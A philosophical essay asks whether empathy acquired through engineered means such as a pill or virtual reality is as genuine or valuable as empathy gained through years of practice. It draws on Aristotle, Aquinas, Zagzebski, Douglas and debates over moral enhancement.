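# Can Engineered or Pretended Means Produce Genuine Empathy? Whether a Virtue Depends on How It Was Acquired

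## What the question asks

Moral enhancement is the deliberate use of drugs, devices or software to make someone morally better, and empathy is one of the traits it aims to improve. Most people acquire empathy through upbringing and long practice. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who acquired it by engineered means, such as a drug, virtual reality or coaching by software, would have the same trait or only something that resembles it. Their answers depend on what they think a virtue is, a question much older than the technology.

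Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, illustrate the problem with two fictional women, Alison and Beth. Both lose their tempers easily, hold petty grudges, give in to xenophobic reflexes and cheat on their taxes and their partners, and friends, family and therapists have told them so. Each is offered a pill that immediately makes its user slow to anger, quick to forgive, tolerant, honest and loyal. Alison declines. She spends years practising altruism and reading the moral thought of different cultures. Her habits slowly change, and she begins to respond to moral reasons that never moved her before. Beth takes the pill because she does not want to make that effort.

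Gordon and colleagues then stipulate that Beth ends up exactly like Alison in her moral beliefs, attitudes and dispositions, and that the change in her is just as durable and deeply rooted. They assume that the pill works so that they can ask whether Beth still lacks anything. Many readers will object that no pill could do what years of reflection do, and that a quick change may not last. They may well be right about every drug that exists, but their objection concerns only whether the pill would work.

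Beth's laziness can unfairly bias the answer, because a reader who thinks less of her may be reacting to it and not to the pill. If she instead takes the pill because she cannot bear to hurt her family for the several more years that Alison's route would take, anyone who still finds her new character second-rate is objecting to the pill itself. The case also needs adapting to empathy, since the traits on the list are mostly restraint and honesty. In the adapted version, the pill changes how Beth responds to suffering, so that she notices what Alison notices and cares as Alison cares. Gordon and colleagues regard such a pill as fantasy, and expect realistic methods to assist a person's own reflection instead of replacing it.

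A comparison with money suggests that Beth lacks nothing. A hundred dollars buys the same groceries whether the shopper earned it, inherited it or won it in a lottery, so the shopkeeper has no reason to ask where it came from. If Beth's concern does everything for a suffering friend that Alison's would, the friend seems to have no reason to ask how Beth acquired it, at least if concern is enough like money.

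### Empathy, skill and motivation

"Empathy" covers several capacities, and a pill might supply one without the others. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, for example by taking their perspective. Affective empathy is sharing, to some degree, what another person feels. Empathic concern, the motivational part of empathy, is caring about another person's welfare for that person's sake. A doctor who notices that a patient is frightened shows cognitive empathy. A doctor whose own stomach tightens in response shows affective empathy. A doctor who wants the patient to be less afraid, and not merely easier to treat, shows empathic concern.

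Definitions of empathy vary considerably. Spaulding's *Empathy Skills and Habits* divides empathy into perspective taking and shared feeling and excludes compassion, while Rueda and Lara's *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* (2020) lists a motivational kind alongside the cognitive and emotional kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* questions even the label "cognitive empathy", because it would apply to someone who infers sadness from a diagnosis of depression, though the inference gives no sense of how the sadness feels from the inside.

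Concern does not require shared feeling. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Batson (2009) gives the example of a bystander who feels concern for an unconscious accident victim. Batson hypothesizes that such concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare, and judges the support from some 35 years of laboratory experiments to be quite strong. Shared feeling is a less dependable source of help. It can overwhelm people and turn into personal distress, in which they feel bad because of another's pain but feel no concern for that person. A pill that raised only Beth's affective empathy might therefore leave her more self-absorbed.

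A related distinction is between moral skill and moral motivation. A moral skill is a learnable ability used in acting well, such as reading distress correctly or finding words that help. Moral motivation is what moves a person to act well, such as concern for someone in pain. People often have the skill without the motivation. Batson points out that chess players and negotiators imagine their opponent's position to defeat them, and Spaulding describes someone who empathises with a hostile colleague to get a raise. Zaki et al. (2016), in *Empathy*, draw a similar distinction when they define empathy as both an "ability and tendency" to share and understand what others feel, although a tendency may be only a habit. Spaulding uses the example of physical fitness, where correct lifting form is a skill, getting to the gym is a habit, and people improve the two in different ways. An engineered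 method could likewise improve someone's reading of faces without increasing their concern, so the skill and the motivation have to be judged separately.

### Virtue

A virtue is a stable trait of perceiving, feeling, choosing and acting well for the right reasons. It involves both skill and motivation, and the classic account of how they fit together is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, when it seems that they must already be just to do them. He replies that a person can produce a correct sentence by luck, or at someone else's suggestion, without being a grammarian. Virtue requires more than skill in grammar does. The agent must act knowingly, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

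A nurse who sits down beside a frightened patient meets Aristotle's conditions if she understands what she is doing, does it for the patient's sake and not because a supervisor is watching, and would do the same at the end of a bad shift. Another nurse might act in the same way without meeting any of these conditions.

None of the three conditions concerns the past, and by stipulation Beth meets them all. But Aristotle also says that the right kind of choice and a firm character result from often doing just and temperate acts, and that without such acts nobody would have even a prospect of becoming good. This could be an observation about how people in fact become virtuous, or part of what being virtuous is. Whether Beth is virtuous depends on which reading is correct.

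Some writers doubt that empathy is a virtue. Spaulding reports an argument by the philosopher Heather Battaly that empathy must be either a skill or a capacity. If it were a skill, people could exercise it for the wrong reasons, which is not true of a virtue. If it were a capacity, it would operate involuntarily and so would earn no praise. Spaulding rejects the dilemma because empathy involves both skills and habits, but agrees that it is not a moral virtue, since it need not aim at living well. Spaulding considers it an intellectual virtue because it always aims at understanding someone, and suggests that the related moral virtue is probably something like caring.

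That conclusion follows from a definition that leaves concern out. If empathy includes empathic concern, the case for calling it a moral virtue is much stronger, though still incomplete, because a person can care intensely about the wrong things or about too few people. There is also no neutral standard of moral improvement to appeal to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) cites Mark Rowlands's point that a follower of Hume might count stronger empathy as moral progress in itself, while an Aristotelian would look for practical wisdom and a Kantian for a better ability to evaluate one's motives. To match Alison, Beth therefore needs concern for others, the skill to act on it, and the judgement to know when it should guide her.

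### What "fake" can mean

People who call engineered empathy fake may have any of three complaints in mind. The first is that the sufferer is unreal. Rueda and Lara, following a model by the psychologist Mark Davis, include among the types of empathy a "fantasy" type that lets people identify with fictitious characters. Batson and colleagues tested whether concern depends on similarity to oneself by asking undergraduate women to read a newspaper article about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a 20-year-old student in one version and a small child, a dog or a puppy in the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers rated their concern at 4.25 for the student, 4.84 for the puppy, 5.22 for the dog and 5.42 for the child. Concern evidently did not depend on similarity. The readers also reported concern for all four Kaylas, though at most one can have existed. An artificial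 medium does not make the sufferer unreal. *Clouds Over Sidra*, a virtual reality film that Rueda and Lara discuss, shows a real 12-year-old Syrian girl in a refugee camp in Jordan and creates only the illusion that the viewer is there with her.

A different complaint is that someone is pretending to a feeling. A call-centre worker who reads sympathy off a script may have no sympathy at all, and here "fake" is exactly the right word, because the feeling is missing. (Whether a pretence kept up for long enough can turn into the real thing is a further matter.)

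Beth is not pretending, and the people she now cares about exist. Her feeling is real, but its cause is artificial. It is easy to call the feeling fake for that reason, but doing so requires an argument, since a laboratory virus can cause a real fever.

Whether a feeling is empathy depends partly on what causes it, which is easy to confuse with how a person came to be disposed to feel it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy, sadness at the sight of a sad face is genuinely empathic only if the person recognises that their attention is on the other and that the sadness is not a reaction to their own life. Suppose a drug simply made Beth sad for an hour, and she happened to spend that hour with a grieving friend. Her mood would match his, but it would not be empathy because it would have nothing to do with him. The pill in the thought experiment instead changes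 what Beth is disposed to feel when she notices grief. Although her disposition then has an unusual origin, each episode of feeling has its ordinary cause, which is the friend in front of her.

### Four questions in one

Even after these distinctions, the question of whether Beth's empathy is "any less genuine" combines four questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

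Whether Beth has the same trait as Alison depends on what the two women are like. Whether her trait is as valuable is a different question, since two people could share a trait while one had the more valuable version, if part of its value lay in how she acquired it. A third question is whether the trait is Beth's own. If someone had slipped the pill into her coffee, she might reasonably wonder whose concern for strangers she was now acting on, however closely it resembled Alison's. Credit, the praise a person deserves for having a trait or acting on it, is a further question. A man raised by gentle parents may be thoroughly kind and deserve little praise for having become so. Another who works at kindness for years and stays cold deserves some praise for trying but still lacks the trait.

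Writers on enhancement do not always distinguish these questions. Gordon and colleagues examine the argument that enhancement diminishes an achievement by removing the effort. The argument is put in terms of an achievement's "value or praiseworthiness", as if losing one meant losing the other. Other critics are more careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on enhancement, they often accept that enhanced people's accomplishments are their own and doubt only that those accomplishments are worth as much. The four questions also do not settle whether anyone should take the pill. Gordon and colleagues ask how many people should suffer mistreatment while Alison takes her time improving, and think the plausible answer is none. Someone could agree and still admire Alison more than a person who took the pill.

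Origin-independence, one answer to the question about sameness, is the claim that whether a person has a moral trait depends only on what they are like now, not on how they became that way. If two people are alike at a given moment in everything that bears on the trait, then either both have it or neither does. What a person is like now must include more than their present behaviour. It also covers what they understand, what they feel, why they choose as they do, how they would respond in situations they have never met, and how stable they are in all this. Stability sounds like a fact about time, but it is a present fact about a person, just as brittleness is a present fact about a glass nobody has dropped.

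On this claim, if Alison has the virtue, so does Beth. The claim does not imply that any actual drug could do what the imaginary pill does, or that a person's history is useless as evidence. Ten years of patient kindness are a good reason to trust someone, while having taken a pill this morning is a poor one, even if the two people are in fact alike. Origin-independence also leaves open whether Beth's trait is worth as much as Alison's, whether it is fully her own and how much credit she deserves. A person might also accept origin-independence for skills but doubt it for motives. The ability to read a frightened face does not seem to depend on where someone learned it, but it is less obvious that a pill could make Beth care about her friend for the friend's own sake.

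## The view that origin does not matter

In the comments under the blog post *Virtue Pills* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote bluntly that the basis of a virtue is irrelevant "so long as you have it". The arguments for this view vary in quality. Some depend on a theory of ethics that many philosophers reject, and one, which involves a miracle, dates back to the thirteenth century.

### The duplicate argument

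The simplest argument for this view starts from the claim that having a virtue means noticing, feeling, choosing and understanding well, reliably and for the right reasons. Alison and Beth are stipulated to be alike in all these respects, both now and in every situation they might meet. If two people are alike in everything a trait consists of, either both have the trait or neither does. So if Alison's empathy is genuine, Beth's is too.

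Alison and Beth must match in every situation they might meet, including ones where Beth's grieving friend becomes tedious, where comforting him would mean losing a promotion, or where the person in pain is someone she dislikes. If Beth would fail one of these tests and Alison would pass it, they are not duplicates and the argument does not apply to them. Many people who distrust the pill are probably imagining a failure of this kind. If so, they distrust a present difference between Beth and Alison rather than the origin of Beth's empathy.

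One of Chappell's readers described a rapist who takes a drug that removes his desire to rape, but who still believes that rape is perfectly acceptable. The reader thought this man had gained no virtue. Someone who holds that origin does not matter can agree, because the man's beliefs still differ from a decent person's.

Other people worry that a pill would make goodness too easy, so that Beth would do the right thing automatically. Chappell answers that decent people do the right thing automatically all the time. They don't spit at passers-by, and they comfort a partner who is upset, without inner struggle. Aristotle ranked the person who has no wish to act badly above the one who has the wish and masters it. If ease disqualified Beth, it would also disqualify Alison, whose years of practice have made kindness come easily to her.

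Understanding is the hardest thing to duplicate. Alison remembers the people she hurt and what she learned from hurting them. Beth has no such history to remember, and using a pill to give her memories of one would be deceiving her. But people often keep what an experience taught them after they have forgotten the experience. A nurse may know that some patients prefer silence to talk without recalling who first showed her. So Beth could in principle have the lesson without the memory. But if some moral understanding consists in remembering one's own past, no pill could make her a duplicate of Alison without deceiving her.

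A critic can accept all of this and still object that the argument assumes what it should prove, because it defines virtue entirely by present facts. Whether some words apply depends on the past. Two women can be alike today in body and mind although only one of them is a widow. A burn from the sun and a burn from a hot lamp might look the same under a microscope, but only the first is a sunburn, whereas a fever is a fever whatever caused it. If "virtue" works like "sunburn", Beth could match Alison in every present respect and still lack the virtue. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, for example, defines a virtue as something that must be acquired.

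Philosophers divide in a similar way over authenticity, which is roughly whether a desire is a person's own. Pugh (2017) explains in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that internalists consider a desire authentic if it passes the person's own psychological scrutiny. Externalists think it must also have the right sort of causal history, and they point to people who want something only because a hypnotist made them want it. But even an externalist can grant that the hypnotised person really has the desire. The origin of Beth's concern could therefore affect whether it is her own without affecting whether she has it.

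The critic is right that two descriptions of the present cannot refute someone who defines virtue by its history. The better reply is to ask why anyone would want a word defined that way. "Sunburn" includes a cause because people want to avoid that cause next time, and "widow" implies a marriage and a death because law and custom attach consequences to them. When people ask whether someone is compassionate, they mostly want to know how that person will treat others and why, and both are facts about what the person is like now. People also use the word to express admiration, and a history of effort may well count towards that. It would be a reason to give Alison more credit, but how much credit she deserves does not settle whether Beth has the trait.

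The complaint is in any case about concern, since few people think that a moral skill depends on where someone learned it.

### Aquinas on virtues given by God

Thomas Aquinas agreed with Aristotle that people can acquire virtues by repeatedly acting well, but he also believed that God puts some virtues into people directly. He called the first kind acquired and the second infused. Quoting Augustine, he said that God works infused virtues "in us without us". *The cause of virtues*, New Advent's English text of one question from the *Summa Theologiae*, includes his discussion of whether infused and acquired virtues belong to the same species, or kind.

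Aquinas begins, as scholastic writers did, with objections to his own position. According to one of them, infused and acquired virtue differ only in origin, since God produces one directly and a creature produces the other. But the first man, whom God made, was of the same species as men born in the usual way, and the eye God gave to the man born blind was the same kind of eye as one that had grown naturally. Infused virtue should therefore be the same in kind as acquired virtue.

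Aquinas rejects the conclusion but accepts the principle behind it. He replies that the miraculous eye was of the same kind as other eyes because it was for the same act. Likewise, if God gave someone by a miracle the virtues that people acquire through their acts, they would be the same kind of virtue. This is very nearly Beth's case, with God in place of the pill.

Aquinas thinks infused virtues differ from acquired ones because they aim at something else. Temperance in eating, by the rule of human reason, means not eating in a way that harms the body or hinders thought. Divine law requires more, including abstinence that brings the body "into subjection". Two diners who refuse a second helping for these different reasons may therefore be exercising different virtues. Aquinas adds that a man's health and a horse's health differ in kind because men and horses have different natures. Acquired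 virtues fit people for human affairs, while infused virtues fit them to be fellow citizens with the saints. A passage on grace in the translation published by the Christian Classics Ethereal Library similarly says that infused virtues dispose people "in a higher way to a higher end".

Origin enters the article only in a consideration Aquinas cites in support of his view before giving his own answer. He notes that the definition of infused virtue contains Augustine's words about God working without us, which cannot apply to acquired virtue. Aquinas's own answer never mentions origin, although this passage, read alone, seems to make it the difference between the two kinds of virtue. If origin were enough to separate them, what he says about the miraculous gift would be false. Miner (2018), in *Infused virtue as virtue simply*, points out that Aquinas quotes Augustine's definition near the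 start of his treatment of virtue in general, even though it does not fit acquired virtues. As a strict test of virtue, the definition would exclude the virtues people gain by practice, which is the opposite of what critics of the pill want.

For Aquinas, a virtue's aim determines its origin. He holds that effects must be proportionate to their causes. Human acts proceed from human reason, so they can produce virtues directed at goods that reason can define, but God must infuse any virtue directed at a higher good. The medieval theologian Duns Scotus was also concerned with a virtue's aim, but he saw no need for God to infuse moral virtues such as temperance. According to Sherwin's *Infused Virtue and the Effects of Acquired Vice*, Scotus thought faith was enough to establish heaven as the goal, and charity could direct acquired virtues towards it.

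Beth and Alison both aim at their friend's welfare for his own sake, so by Aquinas's test they have the same kind of virtue. This does not prove that a virtue, like an eye, is defined by what it does, and someone who thinks virtue is more like a sunburn will reject the comparison. Aquinas's position is still useful because it separates two beliefs that people easily confuse. He believed that people ordinarily gain the natural virtues by practice, but he did not conclude that practice is part of what those virtues are.

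Some modern theists apply the same thought to enhancement. In a 2021 paper, Brummett and Crutchfield argued that theists contradict themselves if they say both that virtue requires a process and that God, who went through no process, is perfectly virtuous. Colgrove, McAllister and Rea, in *Moral Enhancement, Acquired Virtue, and Theism*, reply that God's virtue is only analogous to human virtue, and that anyone who accepts infused virtue already denies that all human virtue must come from a process. They also argue that virtue from an enhancement, if it were genuine, would have the same intrinsic value as any other. They compare it to an influential book that a person could either write over many years or produce instantly by pressing a button. The book would be equally good either way, though the effort might also be valuable. The comparison clarifies their position more than it supports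 it, because a book can be judged without knowing anything about its author, whereas defenders of the process view deny that character can be judged apart from how it was acquired.

### Parity with upbringing

Nobody chooses their temperament or their early training. Aquinas remarks, in New Advent's text, that people's bodily dispositions give one of them an aptitude for pity and another an aptitude for temperance. Thomas Nagel called this sort of thing constitutive luck, meaning luck in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Walker (2003), in *Genetic Virtue*, cites research in which genetic differences account for 30 to 50% of the differences between people in many personality traits. (These figures describe variation across a population. They do not mean that a third or a half of any one person's kindness is genetic.)

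Such facts are the basis of an argument for treating engineered and ordinary empathy alike. A woman with a gentle temperament and kind parents did nothing to bring about either, yet people call her compassion genuine. So a trait is not fake merely because its causes were outside the person's control. Anyone who thinks Beth's pill makes her compassion fake must name some other feature that the pill has and a fortunate childhood lacks. A reader of Chappell's blog described two people who control their anger equally well, one because of a gene and the other because of a pill that supplies what the gene would have. The reader asked why the second should be any less virtuous.

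Walker uses similar reasoning to defend using genetic technology to promote virtue. He separates objections that also apply to education from those that apply only to biotechnology, and argues that neither kind should stop people from doing by biological means what they already try to do by teaching. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, call this the "companions in innocence" argument, which holds that any principled objection to making people better by genetic means would also count against schooling and socialisation. As an example, they quote the philosopher David DeGrazia, who observes that parents and teachers also need some assurance that the values they instil are the right ones. Russell Blackford endorses Walker's thesis in *Genetically engineered people* (2016).

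These writers are mainly discussing what people may do, and so is Neil Levy in his parity principle. In Pugh's account, the principle is that we should judge an intervention in the brain by its benefits and drawbacks, regardless of its type. But a permissible method could still produce only an imitation of empathy, so a separate argument is needed to show that the method doesn't affect whether empathy is genuine.

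That argument works well against the complaint that a pill is unnatural. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, takes three senses of the word from Hume. If "unnatural" means supernatural, a pill is natural. If it means unusual, the complaint will no longer apply once people get used to pills, and novelty is a weak objection anyway. If it means artificial, or involving deliberate human action, then moral self-education is unnatural as well. Restricting the word to technology would make most of medicine unnatural too, and would not explain why technology is a problem. Douglas is asking whether the means are objectionable, but anyone who infers from an artificial cause that the resulting concern is fake faces the same difficulty.

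The line between pills and other methods is not very clear. Pugh recounts Douglas's example of a man who thinks he ought to care more about the global poor. He sets his television to flash disturbing images of poverty too briefly for him to notice, and his sympathy grows. Although this method uses no drug, it seems closer to Beth's pill than to Alison's reading.

Most people do react differently to drugs. Specker and colleagues asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully who might join a four-week programme to increase empathy. Some participants read that the child would take a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and others that the child would play a video game every day. The researchers described both programmes as equally safe and effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the child taking part was about 42 points higher for the game. But many of those who read about the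 pill doubted that it would be safe or would work, or called it superficial because it did not address the causes of the bullying. The survey is therefore good evidence that people distrust drugs, but much weaker evidence that they would think less of a child's compassion if they were convinced that it was deep and lasting, because the researchers did not ask them about that.

If a pill and an upbringing are on a par, however, perhaps both are suspect. Chappell recognized this risk when a reader proposed replacing "pills" with "education" to calm people's intuitions, and he replied that the change might raise worries about brainwashing.

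As a general claim, this reversal is hard to believe. It would mean that the woman with kind parents is not really compassionate. Nor would Alison be, since her willingness to spend years improving herself must have depended partly on a temperament and an education she did not choose. If nobody's empathy is genuine, the word "genuine" no longer distinguishes one person's empathy from another's.

A narrower version of the parity claim is more plausible. Under it, a critic can still object to particular ways of changing people, as long as the critic objects to them wherever they occur. Some upbringings look like indoctrination, while others teach children to think for themselves. Wang (2025), in *Moral Bioenhancement and Virtue Ethics*, argues that religious instruction, parental training and empathy training often pass on particular norms and feelings more directly than a drug that merely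 makes someone more sensitive to suffering. If so, some upbringings are suspect because of how they work on a child, and some drugs might share that fault while others do not.

Parity is also weaker against people who think that virtue requires practice. They can agree that temperament and early training are matters of luck, but reply that these only give a child a start. Aquinas, for example, counts the inborn aptitude for pity as the beginning of a virtue, not the complete virtue. The woman with kind parents has since spent decades acting on her sympathy, misjudging people and being corrected, and these critics can point to that history as something Beth's compassion lacks. To answer them, a defender of Beth has to return to the duplicate argument and ask what those decades contributed that is not already present in both women.

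### Defining virtue by its effects

Consequentialists judge things by their results, so it follows almost directly from their view that a virtue does not depend on how it was acquired. On Julia Driver's account, a moral virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Those consequences depend on the trait itself and the circumstances in which people act on it. Two people with the same trait in the same circumstances will therefore do the same amount of good, however they acquired it, and if one has a virtue, so does the other. Wang notes that consequentialists value a character state for its outcomes and not its history. She thinks Aristotelians should also care less about history, because habituation may be valuable mainly as a reliable way of producing stable virtues that help people flourish.

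Walker starts from a similar idea, that the point of ethics is to make lives and the world better. He also assumes that behaving as a virtuous person does is enough to be virtuous, and admits that philosophers since Aristotle have denied this. The assumption makes the case for engineered virtue too easy. A man who comforts the bereaved because he enjoys being thanked might do it as reliably as Alison, and he would then count as compassionate. Driver's definition has a related weakness for anyone who thinks virtue involves acting for the right reasons, since a trait can have good effects whatever the reasons behind it. People who accept origin-independence on either of these grounds must also accept that virtue doesn't require acting for the right reasons. The duplicate argument avoids this problem because it requires Beth's reasons to match Alison's.

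Origin may still matter indirectly to a consequentialist. If friends trusted Beth less once they knew about the pill, her concern would do less good than Alison's, but the difference would come from how her friends reacted.

Douglas requires less than either account does. He counts someone as morally enhanced if they change in a way that can reasonably be expected to leave them with better motives overall. He explicitly does not claim that such a person has a more moral character, and he tries to stay neutral about what makes a motive good. His main examples involve weakening an emotion that interferes with good motives, such as racial aversion or an impulse to violence. He thinks strengthening sympathy would improve some people, but probably not those who are already overwhelmed by it.

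Douglas also considers the objection, relevant to Beth's laziness, that when people deliberately give themselves new motives, those motives are only as good as the ones that led them to do it. He replies with the case of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally. The behaviour of his fellow protesters sickens him, the conduct of the horrified Jewish onlookers impresses him, and he goes home with much less aversion to Jewish people. His motives are now better, even though racist ones took him to the rally.

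The example makes it hard to believe that a bad earlier motive always spoils a later one. Even if Beth took the pill out of laziness, her present concern for her friend need not be lazy or selfish. But the neo-Nazi changes because he sees cruelty and dignity and responds to both, which is a fairly ordinary way to learn. The case gives no reason to think that a change without that experience and response would be just as good, and Douglas does not use it to show that.

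### What the view leaves open

Colgrove and colleagues hold that virtue is excellent however a person gets it, but they cannot imagine a pill that would produce it. Such a pill would have to permanently change what people think, want and feel, and also give them the knowledge and moral perception to handle particular situations.

Their comparison with a book is also consistent with Alison deserving more praise, because someone who produced a great book by pressing a button would have little to be proud of.

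Douglas defends using such treatments only in a limited case, in which a man freely chooses one for the best possible reasons and it has no side effects. Even then, Douglas concludes only that using it would probably be permissible. A parent who secretly put Beth's pill in a bullying child's breakfast might make the child truly compassionate, but would still be accountable for giving the pill in secret.

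## The view that virtue must be acquired through practice

On the process view, a trait is a virtue, or has a virtue's full value, only if the person acquired it in the right way. Its defenders usually have in mind years of practice, in which the person tries to act well, gets it wrong and tries again. Alison has practiced for years and Beth has not, so on this view Beth lacks something even if nobody could tell them apart today.

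Defenders of the view disagree about what Beth lacks. Some build practice into the definition of virtue, so that her compassion is not a virtue however well she treats her friend. Others allow that it is a virtue but consider it worth less than Alison's. Still others argue that only practice gives people the knowledge a virtuous person needs. If they are right, Beth cannot be just like Alison, because no pill could have taught her what Alison knows. Someone who says that compassion from a drug "wouldn't be the real thing" might mean any of these, and an argument for one may not support the others.

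### Practice as part of what virtue is

In *Virtues of the Mind*, Zagzebski (1996) defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" and gives it two components. The first is a motivation, a lasting tendency to act from a certain kind of emotion towards a certain end, such as other people's well-being in the case of benevolence. The second is reliable success in achieving that end. In *Responses*, Zagzebski (2000) describes someone who acts from kindness but is so inept that he systematically hurts people's feelings. She says he lacks the virtue of kindness, because morality is partly about the condition of the heart and partly about making the world better.

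Beth could have both components today, but the word "acquired" might exclude her. Zagzebski gives two main reasons for including it. The first is that people do not praise a natural capacity or blame a natural defect, because neither is voluntary. Alvarez-Abarejo (2025), in *On Virtue Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, quotes her remark that an animal acting on instinct alone, even a good instinct, has no virtue, and that the same is true of humans. The second is that a virtue is a deep part of a person. Zagzebski suggests thinking of it as a quality people would mention if they had to describe someone after her death. She thinks the time and work needed to acquire a virtue partly explain why it is so deep and lasting, and why we hold people responsible for it. She does not claim that anyone controls the whole process, and she allows that the virtues of creativity may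 not come from habit.

The point about instinct does not count against Beth, because she was not born with her compassion and she took the pill voluntarily. Her compassion could still be a virtue even if her choice deserves little praise. The point about depth is better, but it only explains how traits usually become deep. Depth, like stability, is a fact about what a person is like now. If time and work matter because they make compassion last, then compassion that lasts equally well without them already has what they would have provided. To exclude Beth, Zagzebski would have to hold that time and work matter apart from their effects on the person, and neither of her reasons supports that.

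She also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine, which would make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would refuse it, partly because they want to be a certain way and not just to have certain experiences. He therefore imagined a transformation machine, which would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. As Alvarez-Abarejo recounts, Nozick mentions the feeling that using it "seems like cheating", and he asks whether people who could use it indefinitely often would have anything left to do. That question is about unlimited use, however, and Beth took only one pill and will still have to deal with difficult friends throughout her life.

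Zagzebski's own objection is more precise. The machine might give a weak-willed man the willpower to do what he already knew was right. That would make him morally strong, but he would still have temptations to overcome. A virtuous person has "a habit of feeling as well as acting" and is free of those temptations. Similarly, a machine that supplied only willpower might get Beth to her friend's bedside while she wished she were somewhere else. This is a good objection to a willpower machine, but Beth's pill changes what she feels and wants. The objection applies to her only if such feelings can come only from habit, which is the point in dispute.

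Alvarez-Abarejo rejects the machine too, and compares using it to cheating in a university entrance exam. But the cheat lacks the knowledge the exam tests for, whereas Beth could pass any test of compassion that Alison could. Alvarez-Abarejo also doubts that a machine could embed a trait deeply in someone's character. She argues that even if a better machine could, the user still could not take full credit for improving, but this is no longer an objection that the user lacks the virtue.

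Zagzebski may not need her definition of virtue to hold for every conceivable person. Replying to critics of her theory of knowledge, she says that it is a theory of human knowledge, not an analysis of the concept, and that a virtue theory of ethics is substantive in the same way. If her definition of virtue is also about human beings, "acquired" may only describe how people come to have virtues. Whether Beth is an exception would then depend on whether a pill could give her everything that practice gives Alison.

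Some of what people gain through practice is skill, which Zagzebski distinguishes from virtue. Skills help people with good motives act effectively. Her examples include knowing what to say to the bereaved, which goes with compassion, and giving without embarrassing the recipient, which goes with generosity. A person who speaks Japanese can choose not to speak it and still have the skill, but someone who keeps choosing not to be kind when kindness matters is not a kind person. A virtue also has an opposite, a vice, while the only opposite of a skill is not having it. She concludes that motivation matters more than effectiveness in defining a virtue, and less in defining a skill.

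Stichter, in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, thinks she exaggerates the difference. Researchers often estimate that expertise takes ten years or 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, which means continually attempting things one cannot yet do. Few people persist at this without strong motivation. Stichter suggests that virtues are the moral skills, whose use always seems to matter. But the motivation to master a skill is different from the motivation that makes someone compassionate. The negotiators Batson mentions might spend ten years learning to read their opponents without coming to care about them. So even if virtues are a special kind of skill, practice could be essential to reading distress but much less important to caring about it.

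### Whether hard-won virtue is worth more

Someone can grant that Beth has the virtue and still think less of it. The philosopher of religion John Hick defended a principle of this kind while trying to explain why a good God would allow suffering. Hick thought God made people imperfect and put them in an uncertain world full of temptation so that they could become good through their own free choices. Brummett and Crutchfield, in *Two Internal Critiques for Theists Who Oppose Moral Enhancement*, quote Hick's principle that virtues formed in a person as "a hard-won deposit of her own right decisions" are "intrinsically more valuable" than virtues created in her ready-made.

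The principle compares two kinds of virtue, so it assumes that ready-made virtue is possible. Suppose Alison has a brother who is now exactly as kind as she is, but started out gentler and needed two years of effort where she needed ten. Hick's principle seems to have the odd consequence that her kindness is worth more than his. Many people would admire her more for the effort, but it is hard to believe that his friends are getting an inferior kindness. A sensible parent who could bring up a kind child without much misery would not add some to improve the result. Colgrove and colleagues draw a distinction that applies here, between the value of effort and the value of its product. They add that virtue plus a difficult process is not always better than virtue alone.

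Brummett and Crutchfield count Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics in the early 2000s, among the defenders of hard-won virtue. They quote his remark that "a drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage". Kass is right, but mainly because fearlessness isn't courage, however someone acquires it. Courage involves judging which dangers are worth facing, and a man born without fear may be no better at that than one who took a drug. Similarly, a drug that made people cry at funerals would not produce compassion, and neither would practice that produced only tears.

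Kass may not have thought that hardship mattered most. Colgrove and colleagues quote him as saying that virtuous agency is "less the exertions of good character against hardship" than the conduct of an alert person whose deeds come from his own will and knowledge. As the thought experiment describes her, Beth is such a person after she takes the pill.

Brummett and Crutchfield challenge religious believers who say virtue requires a process by pointing to God's virtue, which never went through one. They expect believers to reply that only finite creatures need a process. They answer that an all-powerful God could have made any logically possible world, so if fully valuable virtue can exist without a process, they see no explanation for why God would design a world to produce it slowly. They add that a rule for "creatures like us" might not cover people genetically edited before birth to have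 a higher moral status.

Colgrove and colleagues reply that God's virtue is only analogous to ours and that God can infuse virtue directly. They add that believers can hold that God can have valuable virtue without a process of acquiring it, but that this is logically impossible for creatures. Believers can also follow Augustine, who thought that God made some creatures knowing they would not sin and others knowing they would, since a good world can contain goods of unequal value. Colgrove and colleagues say that the example of edited genes changes the subject from making better human beings to making something other than human beings.

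These replies show that the believers' position is consistent, but not that it is true, since nobody in the exchange explains why a creature's virtue would need a process when God's does not. Hick's principle, as worded, avoids the contradiction more simply. It ranks virtue that people gain by effort above virtue that someone creates in them, and on the traditional view God's virtue is neither. Readers who do not believe in God cannot conclude anything about Beth from this dispute. Still, the fact that so many believers have accepted the idea of goodness without a history at least suggests that it is not obviously nonsense.

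Brummett and Crutchfield also argue that insisting on the slow route is selfish. They adapt Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A woman can reach the child by a short, easy path or by a long one full of obstacles that will improve her character. She takes the long path, finds the child dead and tells the parents that this is better because she has become a better person. Brummett and Crutchfield think that people who refuse an effective moral enhancement are like her, since others go on suffering while they work on themselves. A defender might say that the slow route is better only when other things are equal. Brummett and Crutchfield reply that anyone who lets the benefits to other people outweigh its value has become a consequentialist.

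Colgrove and colleagues argue that people can combine enhancement with practice. A figure skater who takes a performance-enhancing drug can still train, and a person who takes a moral enhancement can still work on her character. They also point out that people acquire virtue partly by helping others, so a woman who wants to become compassionate should run straight to the pond. Checking whether one is acting well is different from putting one's own interests first. Finally, because Brummett and Crutchfield's pill does not exist, they have no evidence that it would reduce suffering.

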